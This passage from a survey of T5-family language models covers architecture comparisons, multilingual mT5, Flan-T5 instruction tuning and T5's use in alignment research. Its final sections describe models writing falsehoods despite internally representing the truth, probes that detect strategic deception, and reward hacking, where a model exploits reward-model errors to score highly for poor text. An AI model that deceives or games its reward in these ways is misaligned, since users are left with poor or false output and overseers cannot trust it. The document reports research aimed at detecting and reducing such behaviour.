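The ranking changed when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the models on many tasks written as prompts and tested them on 11 datasets that were not in the fine-tuning mixture. The encoder-decoder pretrained with span corruption averaged 60.6%, against 55.2% for a prefix language model with the same pretraining and 51.4% for the plain decoder-only model pretrained on next-token prediction. On the larger collection, the encoder-decoder led the plain model by only 0.9 points. An encoder-decoder pretrained on next-token prediction scored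 45.8% on the 11 datasets, the worst of the six combinations. T5's design thus held up after fine-tuning, but only when the encoder-decoder was combined with span corruption, and it needed twice the memory.

They also looked for a way to get both strengths from one training run. They recommended pretraining a plain decoder-only model on next-token prediction, then letting it attend to the whole input and continuing training on gap filling. The switch took 30% of the tokens needed to train such a model from scratch. After fine-tuning, the converted model scored 54.9% on the 11 datasets, better than the plain model but well behind the encoder-decoder.

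### Why encoder-decoders lost ground

Decoder-only models have nonetheless largely replaced encoder-decoders for general-purpose tasks, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers. In *What happened to BERT & T5?*, Yi Tay, a co-founder of the AI company Reka who formerly worked at Google Brain, gives several reasons for the shift.

The main drawback of gap filling (span corruption), which Tay calls "loss exposure", is that it trains the model on only a small part of the text it processes. In the 2022 experiments, the training loss covered about 18% of tokens with gap filling and all of them with plain next-token prediction. Gap filling also rearranges text in an unnatural way, which makes the model awkward to prompt with examples. Encoder-decoders have a practical drawback too. Their input and output each need a fixed allowance of tokens, and padding a short input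 wastes computation. In Tay's experience, reading in both directions helps small models a lot but is generally optional in large ones.

Some of these reasons are weaker than others. Despite its low loss exposure, span corruption performed best after fine-tuning in a 2022 comparison of models with similar computing budgets. Packing several texts together removes most of the padding, and both the T5 team and the 2022 group did this in training. Tay describes the point about large models as mostly anecdotal. He also separates architecture from pretraining task, since an encoder-decoder can train on next-token prediction and a decoder-only model can fill gaps. Many later models, especially those for code, combine the two tasks.

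Alexander, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Block-Based Double Decoders*, offer some evidence for the loss-exposure argument. They trained models with up to 100 million parameters on up to 1 billion tokens, then briefly trained each to continue a passage. The encoder-decoder pretrained with span corruption ended with a prediction loss about 0.7 nats higher than the decoder-only model's, meaning it gave the correct next token about half as much probability on average. At every computing budget, larger encoder-decoders did worse than smaller ones, which Alexander and colleagues attribute to a shortage of training signal. However, the budgets were tiny by current standards, and the test was text prediction, which favours models pretrained on it.

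They also point out a drawback that T5's benchmarks could not reveal. Companies often put the same long instructions before every user's request. A decoder-only model can process these instructions once and reuse the result. In an encoder that reads in both directions, every vector depends on the whole input, so changing the end means processing all of it again. Their proposed model keeps two stacks, but both read from left to right, and it learns from every token. It came within about 0.2 nats of the decoder-only model and used at least two thirds less memory to store attention results during generation.

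### The 2025 comparison at equal size

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, attribute the shift mostly to the success of the GPT models, not to any failing of encoder-decoders. The team, at Google DeepMind, built an updated encoder-decoder, RedLLM, and compared it with a decoder-only model at five sizes from 150 million to 8 billion parameters. Both processed about 1.6 trillion tokens before instruction tuning, which is training on many tasks phrased as instructions. Unlike the 2022 group, they gave both models about the same number of parameters, so the encoder-decoder needed roughly half the computation.

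The table shows average zero-shot scores over 13 tasks. In the last column, the decoder-only model could read the input in both directions during instruction tuning.

| Size | RedLLM, pretrained | Decoder-only, pretrained | RedLLM, tuned | Decoder-only, tuned | Decoder-only, tuned, two-way input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150M | 18.11 | 21.14 | 31.23 | 29.97 | 33.73 |
| 1B | 18.82 | 24.39 | 48.55 | 43.70 | 50.12 |
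| 2B | 19.38 | 26.29 | 50.19 | 53.84 | 56.15 |
| 4B | 19.39 | 28.12 | 55.61 | 54.63 | 58.07 |
| 8B | 20.04 | 31.13 | 59.69 | 58.26 | 63.03 |

Before tuning, RedLLM was far behind and barely improved with size. After tuning, it led at four of the five sizes, usually by a small margin. But the decoder-only model with two-way input beat it at every size, though this lead shrank to 1.2 points at 8 billion parameters when the prompt included worked examples. As in the 2019 results, much of the encoder's benefit came from reading in both directions.

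RedLLM's clearest advantage is efficiency. It processed more examples per second in training and in use, and after tuning it gave nearly the best quality for any amount of computation in use. During pretraining, though, the decoder-only model performed better at most computing budgets, especially large ones. RedLLM also handled texts much longer than those in its training more smoothly, but its predictions were often worse on texts under about 4,000 tokens.

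The comparison may understate what an encoder-decoder can do. Zhang and colleagues pretrained RedLLM to write the second half of a passage from the first. They chose this task for simplicity and left others to future work. In 2022, an encoder-decoder pretrained on this kind of task had scored almost 15 points lower after fine-tuning than one pretrained with span corruption.

### T5Gemma: converting a decoder-only model

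Developers who want an encoder-decoder no longer have to train one from nothing. Zhang, Moiseev and colleagues (2025), in *Encoder-Decoder Gemma*, converted Gemma 2, Google's family of open decoder-only models, into T5Gemma:

1. They copied the Gemma weights into the encoder and let it read in both directions.
2. They copied the same weights into the decoder, which still writes from left to right.
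3. Gemma has no layers for attending to an encoder, so they started these from copies of its self-attention weights.
4. They trained the whole model on up to 2 trillion more tokens.

The encoder and decoder can also differ in size. A 9-billion-parameter encoder with a 2-billion-parameter decoder suits tasks such as summarisation, where understanding the input is harder than writing the output. When the sizes differ, the new attention layers start from random weights and train alone for the first 1,000 steps.

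After reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people prefer, T5Gemma with a 2-billion-parameter encoder and a 2-billion-parameter decoder (2B-2B) averaged 46.1 across a set of benchmarks. Gemma 2 2B averaged 39.0. T5Gemma 9B-9B averaged 64.5, compared with 59.6 for Gemma 2 9B. T5Gemma 9B-2B, which pairs the larger encoder with the smaller decoder, scored 50.6 and answered about as fast as Gemma 2 2B. T5Gemma 2B-2B was worse than Gemma 2 2B at translation, scoring 59.9 against 65.2.

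T5Gemma had twice Gemma's parameters and extra training, so its designers tested other explanations for its higher scores. Training the small Gemma on another 6 trillion tokens raised its average before instruction tuning from 47.9 to 48.6, still short of T5Gemma's 49.7. Extra training therefore does not fully explain T5Gemma's 1.8-point lead at that stage, but the designers did not repeat the test for the seven-point lead after human feedback. Making the encoder read only from left to right lowered T5Gemma's average after instruction tuning by 4.7 points, though it remained above Gemma's. The study did not include a Gemma model with two-way reading of the input, the variant that did best in the RedLLM comparison.

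*T5Gemma 2* (Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Gemma 3 and added support for images and longer inputs. The models come in three sizes, in which the encoder and the decoder each have nominally 270 million, 1 billion or 4 billion parameters. A separate, frozen network turns each image into 256 vectors for the encoder. As in the original T5, the encoder and decoder share one table of token vectors. This cut the total number of parameters by 10.5% in a test model with almost no loss of quality. The decoder also attends to the input and to its own output in one step instead of two, which cut parameters by another 6.5% but lowered quality by about 0.3 points.

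T5Gemma 2 also returned to gap filling. Its pretraining used UL2, a mixture of tasks that remove spans of different lengths and different proportions of the text. One task removes three quarters of the text in a single piece. In tests on the two smaller models, UL2 did better than training them to continue a passage while imitating a larger model's predictions.

Before instruction tuning, the largest T5Gemma 2 performed about as well as Gemma 3 4B on most kinds of task. It did better on long inputs, averaging 57.1 against 50.7, but worse at recalling facts, scoring 53.1 against 65.7 on TriviaQA. After light instruction tuning, it averaged higher than Gemma 3 in all five areas tested, including long inputs, where it scored 62.5 against 50.1. Again, the encoder-decoder had about twice the language parameters and some 2 trillion extra tokens of training.

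### Other uses for an encoder

The separation of reading and writing has found a new use in diffusion language models, which fill in several masked tokens at once rather than one at a time. These models often work block by block, so in training they need both a clean copy of the text and a masked one. A single stack must process both copies, while an encoder-decoder can send the clean text through one set of layers and the masked text through another. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, trained about 1,700 models to measure how much computation this saves. With blocks of 32 tokens, a single-stack diffusion model needed 9.6 times the computation of an ordinary next-token model to predict text equally well, and an encoder-decoder needed 7.8 times. With blocks of four tokens, the figures were 4.1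 and 3.0. Two stacks needed less training computation than one at every block size tested, but an ordinary decoder-only model still needed the least.

An encoder can also work alone. Tay recalls that when the decoder was inconvenient, researchers removed it and found that T5's encoder performed about as well as BERT. Image generators use the encoder to turn a prompt into vectors that guide the picture. Google's Imagen (2022) used a frozen T5 encoder, as did FLUX.1 (2024), from Germany's Black Forest Labs. For FLUX.2 (2025), the company replaced T5 with a Mistral model that handles both text and images and is built around a decoder-only language model.

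## mT5, Flan-T5 and the use of T5 in alignment research

T5 can train on many datasets at once because each is only a set of string pairs. Its builders must decide how often to draw from each one. If they draw from a dataset too rarely, the model does not learn the task, and if they draw from a small dataset too often, the model memorises it. Google faced the same decision when it extended T5 to other languages and to written instructions.

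### How much of each dataset to use

Drawing examples in proportion to dataset size would let the largest dataset crowd out the rest. The T5 team therefore capped the size that any dataset could count for. If dataset m has eₘ examples and the cap is K, the probability of drawing the next example from it is

rₘ = min(eₘ, K) / Σₙ min(eₙ, K)

Suppose a mixture has 40 million translated sentences, 400,000 entailment questions and a task with 250 examples. Without a cap, translation makes up 99% of the draws. With a cap of K = 524,288, translation makes up 57%, entailment 43% and the smallest task 0.03%.

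A second method adds a temperature T. It raises each rₘ to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, and higher values bring the shares closer together. The team compared these methods on the 220-million-parameter baseline:

| Training | SuperGLUE | English–French |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, then separate fine-tuning | 71.36 | 39.82 |
| Multi-task, equal shares | 63.37 | 34.31 |
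| Multi-task, K = 65,536 | 69.95 | 34.99 |
| Multi-task, K = 524,288 | 67.30 | 36.30 |
| Multi-task, T = 2 | 69.92 | 36.72 |
| Multi-task (K = 524,288), then fine-tuning | 71.03 | 39.80 |

The multi-task mixtures included the unlabelled text as one more task. No single cap suited every task. SuperGLUE did best with the smallest cap, while French translation improved with every increase up to about 2 million. All the purely multi-task runs in the table scored lower than separate fine-tuning, even though the team could pick the best saved copy of the model for each task. Fine-tuning after multi-task training closed most of the gap, and the remaining 0.33-point difference on SuperGLUE is within the noise.

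In another test, the team left one task out of the training mixture, then fine-tuned the model on the omitted task. Repeating this for every task gave a SuperGLUE score of 71.68, so training on many tasks had not made the model worse at learning a new one.

### mT5 and its 101 languages

In *mT5*, Xue, Constant and colleagues (2020) changed the T5 recipe as little as possible to make a multilingual version. They built its corpus, mC4, from all 71 monthly Common Crawl snapshots then available, because one month holds too little text in the rarer languages. They replaced C4's punctuation rule, since many languages do not use English full stops, with a requirement that pages have at least three lines of 200 or more characters. They retained the blocklist approach and lowered the minimum language-detection confidence from C4's 99% to 70%.

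The five mT5 models range from 300 million to 13 billion parameters. They are larger than their T5 counterparts because the vocabulary grew from 32,000 tokens to 250,000. Each model trained on about 1 trillion tokens, as T5 had.

To share those tokens out, Xue and colleagues made the probability of drawing from a language proportional to |L|^α, where |L| is the number of examples in that language. This is temperature scaling again, with α in place of 1/T and no cap. For two languages whose data differ 100 to 1, the shares are:

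| α | Larger language | Smaller language |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.7 | 96.2% | 3.8% |
| 0.3 | 79.9% | 20.1% |
| 0.2 | 71.5% | 28.5% |

Google chose 0.3, which means training draws any given page in the smaller language about 25 times as often as one in the larger. The team tested the choice on XNLI, a multilingual entailment task, after fine-tuning the 1.2-billion-parameter model on English examples alone. Average accuracy was 81.1% at 0.3 and 80.7% at both 0.2 and 0.7. Some individual languages changed more than the average. Moving from 0.3 to 0.7 raised accuracy in Russian from 81.5% to 82.8% but lowered it in Swahili from 75.4% to 70.6%. XNLI covers only about 15 languages, so the test is weak evidence about the rarest languages in mC4.

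The largest mT5 scored 85.0% on XNLI, against 81.4% for the best earlier model in the comparison. Covering 101 languages made the small models somewhat worse at English. On SQuAD, an English reading test, the smallest mT5 gave the exact answer 76.4% of the time and the smallest T5 79.1%. The largest mT5 did so 90.4% of the time and the largest T5 91.3%.

### Accidental translation

In 2019 the T5 team had never seen an invalid label from a model fine-tuned on the task. But mT5 did produce invalid answers when Xue and colleagues fine-tuned it on English reading questions and tested it in other languages. The right answer was a phrase copied from the passage, but the model sometimes put it into English. It turned the Spanish "seis años" into "six years", and it began the Russian word for chloroplast in Latin letters before finishing it in Cyrillic.

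The likely cause is that every target in fine-tuning was English, which steadily lowers the probability of tokens from other languages. One remedy would be to let the model choose only among phrases in the passage, but that would give up the text-to-text format and would not work for summaries. Xue and colleagues instead mixed the multilingual pretraining task back into fine-tuning, at a ratio of 1 to 100. They removed sentinels from the task's targets, because sentinels had appeared in answers, and lowered α to 0.1 so that the languages had nearly equal shares. In the two smallest models, where the problem was worst, the share of answers not found in the passage fell by more than 70%.

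Some of those answers were not real mistakes. In Thai, Hindi and Chinese, many differed from the passage only in how characters were encoded. In Russian and Arabic, the model sometimes changed a case ending, and native speakers judged the examples they checked more grammatical than the reference answers.

### What volunteers found in mC4

For *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) recruited 51 volunteers to read samples from five multilingual web corpora, usually 100 lines per language. The mC4 samples covered 48 languages. With each language weighted equally, 72.4% of the lines were acceptable text in the right language, 16.0% were in the wrong language and 11.4% were not language at all. In nine of the 48 languages, less than half of the text was usable.

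When the languages are weighted by size, the acceptable share rises to 92.7%. English makes up 36% of mC4's sentences, and the eight largest languages had almost no faults, so a test on major languages would miss the problem. Much of the "Shona" text is Kinyarwanda, and much of the "Hawaiian" is Twi, a language of Ghana.

These figures are rough because Kreutzer and colleagues deliberately looked at the smallest languages, some volunteers did not speak the language they were judging, and volunteers were told to be lenient. The finding still matters more for mT5 than the amount of affected text suggests. Languages with less text in mC4 tend to have lower-quality text, and an exponent of 0.3 means that training repeats the smallest languages' text most often. A model can therefore make many extra passes over text labelled Shona without learning much of the language.

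### Why T5 responded poorly to prompts

Models pretrained on span corruption respond poorly to prompts. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) suggest that this is because a T5 model pretrained on this task alone has been trained only on text containing sentinels, with targets that always begin with one. Fine-tuning quickly overrides the resulting tendency to output sentinels by changing the decoder, which a prompt cannot do.

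They tested the idea with prompt tuning, which freezes the model and trains only a short series of vectors placed before the input. Only two of the five sizes of ordinary span-corruption model worked well. On many tasks the middle sizes never produced a valid label and scored zero, usually because they copied part of the input or wrote nothing. Putting a sentinel at the start of each target hardly helped.

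More pretraining did help, this time on continuing a passage from its opening. Results kept improving up to 100,000 steps, a tenth of the length of T5's original pretraining. With these adapted models, prompt tuning matched full fine-tuning on SuperGLUE at 11 billion parameters. But when Lester and colleagues gave the adapted models GPT-3's hand-written prompts, the scores were far below those of GPT-3 models of similar size. The extra next-token training had taught T5 to write normal text but not to follow instructions.

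### T0

Instruction tuning addresses that gap. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) instruction-tuned the adapted 11-billion-parameter T5 and called the result T0. They collected 62 datasets covering 12 kinds of task, and 36 volunteers wrote templates that turn each example into a request. An entailment template might read "If {Premise} is true, is it also true that {Hypothesis}?", with "yes", "maybe" or "no" as the target. They mixed the datasets using T5's cap, which they set at 500,000 examples divided by the number of templates.

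They kept four kinds of task out of training, including entailment and working out what a pronoun refers to. T0 matched or beat GPT-3, which is 16 times larger, on nine of 11 datasets from those four. One of the two exceptions was HellaSwag, which tests choosing a likely continuation. Removing the instructions there raised T0's median accuracy from 33.65% to 57.93%.

Variety in the wording also helped. Going from one template per dataset to an average of 5.7 raised the median score on eight of the 11 datasets and narrowed the spread between prompts on seven. For multiple-choice questions, though, Sanh and colleagues computed the probability of each option and took the most likely one as T0's answer. This ruled out invalid answers, so the scores do not measure how often T0 would have written a usable answer on its own.

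### Flan-T5

Google introduced its own version, Flan-T5, in *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models* (October 2022), by Chung, Hou and colleagues. The catalogue *Transformer models* (2023) lists five sizes from 80 million to 11 billion parameters, all under an open licence. According to the survey *Large Language Models* (2024), the training mixture has 1,836 tasks from 473 datasets. Some prompts contain only an instruction, some add a few solved examples, and some include a chain of thought, which is reasoning written out before the answer.

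Instruction tuning raised the 3-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU, a test of school and professional knowledge, from 25.7%, about what guessing would give, to 52.4%. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, had scored 43.9%. The tuning takes little computation compared with pretraining. For PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter decoder-only model, it used 0.2% as much computation as pretraining and raised the average score by 9.4 points.

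In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) removed one training component at a time to find out which mattered. The table shows the 3-billion-parameter model's MMLU scores, first with an instruction alone and then with solved examples in the prompt.

| Training mixture | Instruction alone | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 50.3 | 52.4 |
| Without chain of thought | 47.5 | 46.9 |
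| Without solved examples | 47.3 | 38.7 |
| Without balanced shares | 45.4 | 45.8 |
| Without reversed tasks | 41.7 | 41.2 |

A reversed task gives the model an answer and has it write the question. Reversing tasks, an easy way to make new ones, had the largest effect on the score for prompts that contained only an instruction. Including solved examples in training also improved results on these prompts, although Longpre and colleagues had expected a trade-off.

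For every model size but the smallest, scores on tasks outside the training mixture kept improving with more training tasks, up to the full 1,836. On tasks inside the mixture, scores peaked at around 200 tasks and then declined. To set each source's share of the mixture, Longpre and colleagues left out one source at a time to see which ones mattered, then chose the final weights by intuition.

The 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 also beat OPT-IML, an instruction-tuned decoder-only model 58 times its size, which scored 49.1% and 47.1% on the same two MMLU tests. The two projects used largely the same tasks, so the number of tasks probably does not explain the result. The models differ in pretraining, architecture and prompt format, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of these differences. Flan-T5 is also a better starting point than T5 for fine-tuning on a single task, since it reaches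 higher accuracy in fewer steps.

### Delphi and learned moral judgements

Alignment research is about making AI systems act as people intend. T5 was practical for this work because Google had published the weights, so outsiders could retrain the models and inspect their internal vectors, which they could not do with GPT-3. The text-to-text format also works for any judgement that can be written as text.

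Delphi, a model from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, outputs a moral verdict on a short description of a situation. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) built it by fine-tuning an 11-billion-parameter T5, already trained on common-sense questions, on 1.7 million moral judgements from crowdworkers, people paid for small online tasks. Delphi labels "killing a bear" wrong, "killing a bear to save a child" okay, and "killing a bear to please a child" wrong.

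Delphi agreed with the crowdworkers on 92.8% of the judgements held back from training, against 60.2% for GPT-3, but this comparison overstates Delphi's advantage. A later paper, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), reports that GPT-3 reached 82.8% once its prompt included examples, and that GPT-4 scored 79.5% without any. Delphi reached 86.9% with only 0.1% of its training examples. Some of its lead probably comes from learning how this dataset's annotators answer, which is information a general-purpose model doesn't have.

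Delphi's public demonstration drew more than four million queries. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* describes how easily visitors obtained racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts. A disclaimer appeared on the website within days. Delphi also had trouble judging illegal acts. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes an example from Delphi's makers, that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light.

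In *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), Talat, Blix and colleagues objected to the Delphi project itself. Jiang and colleagues had called Delphi descriptive, meaning it reports what people think. Talat and colleagues replied that a system which answers "it's wrong" to any new situation is telling people what they ought to do. They also argued that an average of opinions cannot replace ethics, because people work out their values by arguing and dissenting, and that nobody can hold a program responsible for its verdicts. Some of the training items, such as whether to drink soy milk with a soy allergy, were not moral questions. Much of the material came from Reddit, although Jiang and colleagues described the judgements as diverse.

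The 2025 article partly concedes the last point. It describes Delphi as predicting the judgements of US participants, says that the annotators were mainly educated and white, and does not claim that their judgements are correct. It defends learning from examples by citing the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 to look for patterns in many people's moral judgements and later added that principles of justice must correct them. Jiang and colleagues therefore tested two hybrids that combine Delphi with explicit rules. The narrower description makes clear what the 92.8% measures, but it does less to answer the objection about norms, since a user still reads "it's wrong" as a verdict. The gap between Delphi and GPT-4 also doesn't show how Delphi would compare with the models of 2026, but the objections apply whichever model gives the verdict.

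### Finding what a model knows without labels

A model may write something false even when its internal vectors contain the right answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for that answer without telling their method which statements were true. They turned each question into two statements, x⁺ with the answer "yes" and x⁻ with the answer "no", and took the model's internal vector for each. They then trained a probe, a small classifier p that reads the vectors, to minimise

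[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second stops the probe from settling on 0.5 for both. Three of the six models tested were T5 or models derived from it, including T0. Across ten datasets, the probe was about four points more accurate on average than asking the models directly.

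Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* that properties other than truth can also meet these two conditions. For any yes/no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, a probe can set p(x⁺) = 1 and p(x⁻) = 0 when the question has the property, and the reverse when it does not. Both terms are then zero for every question, but the probe detects mentions of animals. When they added one of two irrelevant words to each question in their experiments, the probe often learned to tell the words apart instead of the answers. They found such failures in T5, Flan-T5 and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter decoder-only model.

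The proof concerns the training loss, so it applies to current models as much as to T5. It shows that a low loss is no evidence that a probe has found the truth, though it does not show that probes always fail. Later work has often returned to labelled data. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) trained probes on the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, using labelled examples of honesty and deception. The probes separated honest from deceptive answers well in most tests.

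### Learning from human preferences

Flan-T5 learned from fixed correct answers, but for a summary or a piece of advice people can more easily say which of two versions they prefer. The usual method at the time trained a reward model to predict these preferences, then used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high scores. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, replaced the reinforcement learning with a simpler loss. For an input x, a preferred summary y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, it is

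max(0, δ − log p(y⁺ | x) + log p(y⁻ | x))

plus a term that keeps the model close to its earlier fine-tuning. The loss reaches zero once the preferred summary's log-probability is higher by the margin δ. If δ is 1 and the log-probabilities are −20 for the preferred summary and −19.5 for the rejected one, the loss is 1.5, and training pushes the two apart.

T5 suited both parts of the method. One T5 model generated the summaries, and another took two candidates as input and generated text indicating which was better, so the comparison was also a text-to-text task. On summaries of Reddit posts, the results were competitive with reinforcement learning and took less computation and memory. The evidence comes mainly from this one task, where answers are short. Direct preference optimisation, which appeared the same month and also avoids reinforcement learning, became much more widely used.

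Any such method is affected by faults in whatever judges the answers. A language model can learn to exploit a reward model's errors and get high scores for poor text, which researchers call reward hacking. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether combining several reward models makes them harder to exploit. They pretrained T5 repeatedly from different random starting points, turned each copy into a reward model, and combined the scores. For comparison, they built ensembles whose members shared one pretrained model and differed only in fine-tuning.

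Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than the other kind, and both usually did better than a single reward model. Neither kind eliminated reward hacking, because the members often made the same mistakes. If all of them overrate long answers, for example, combining their scores doesn't remove the error. T5's modest size made the experiment possible, since few groups could afford to pretrain a frontier model several times. But because T5 is small, the size of the benefit may not carry over to today's much larger reward models. The shared mistakes are more likely to carry over wherever reward models learn from the same preference data.
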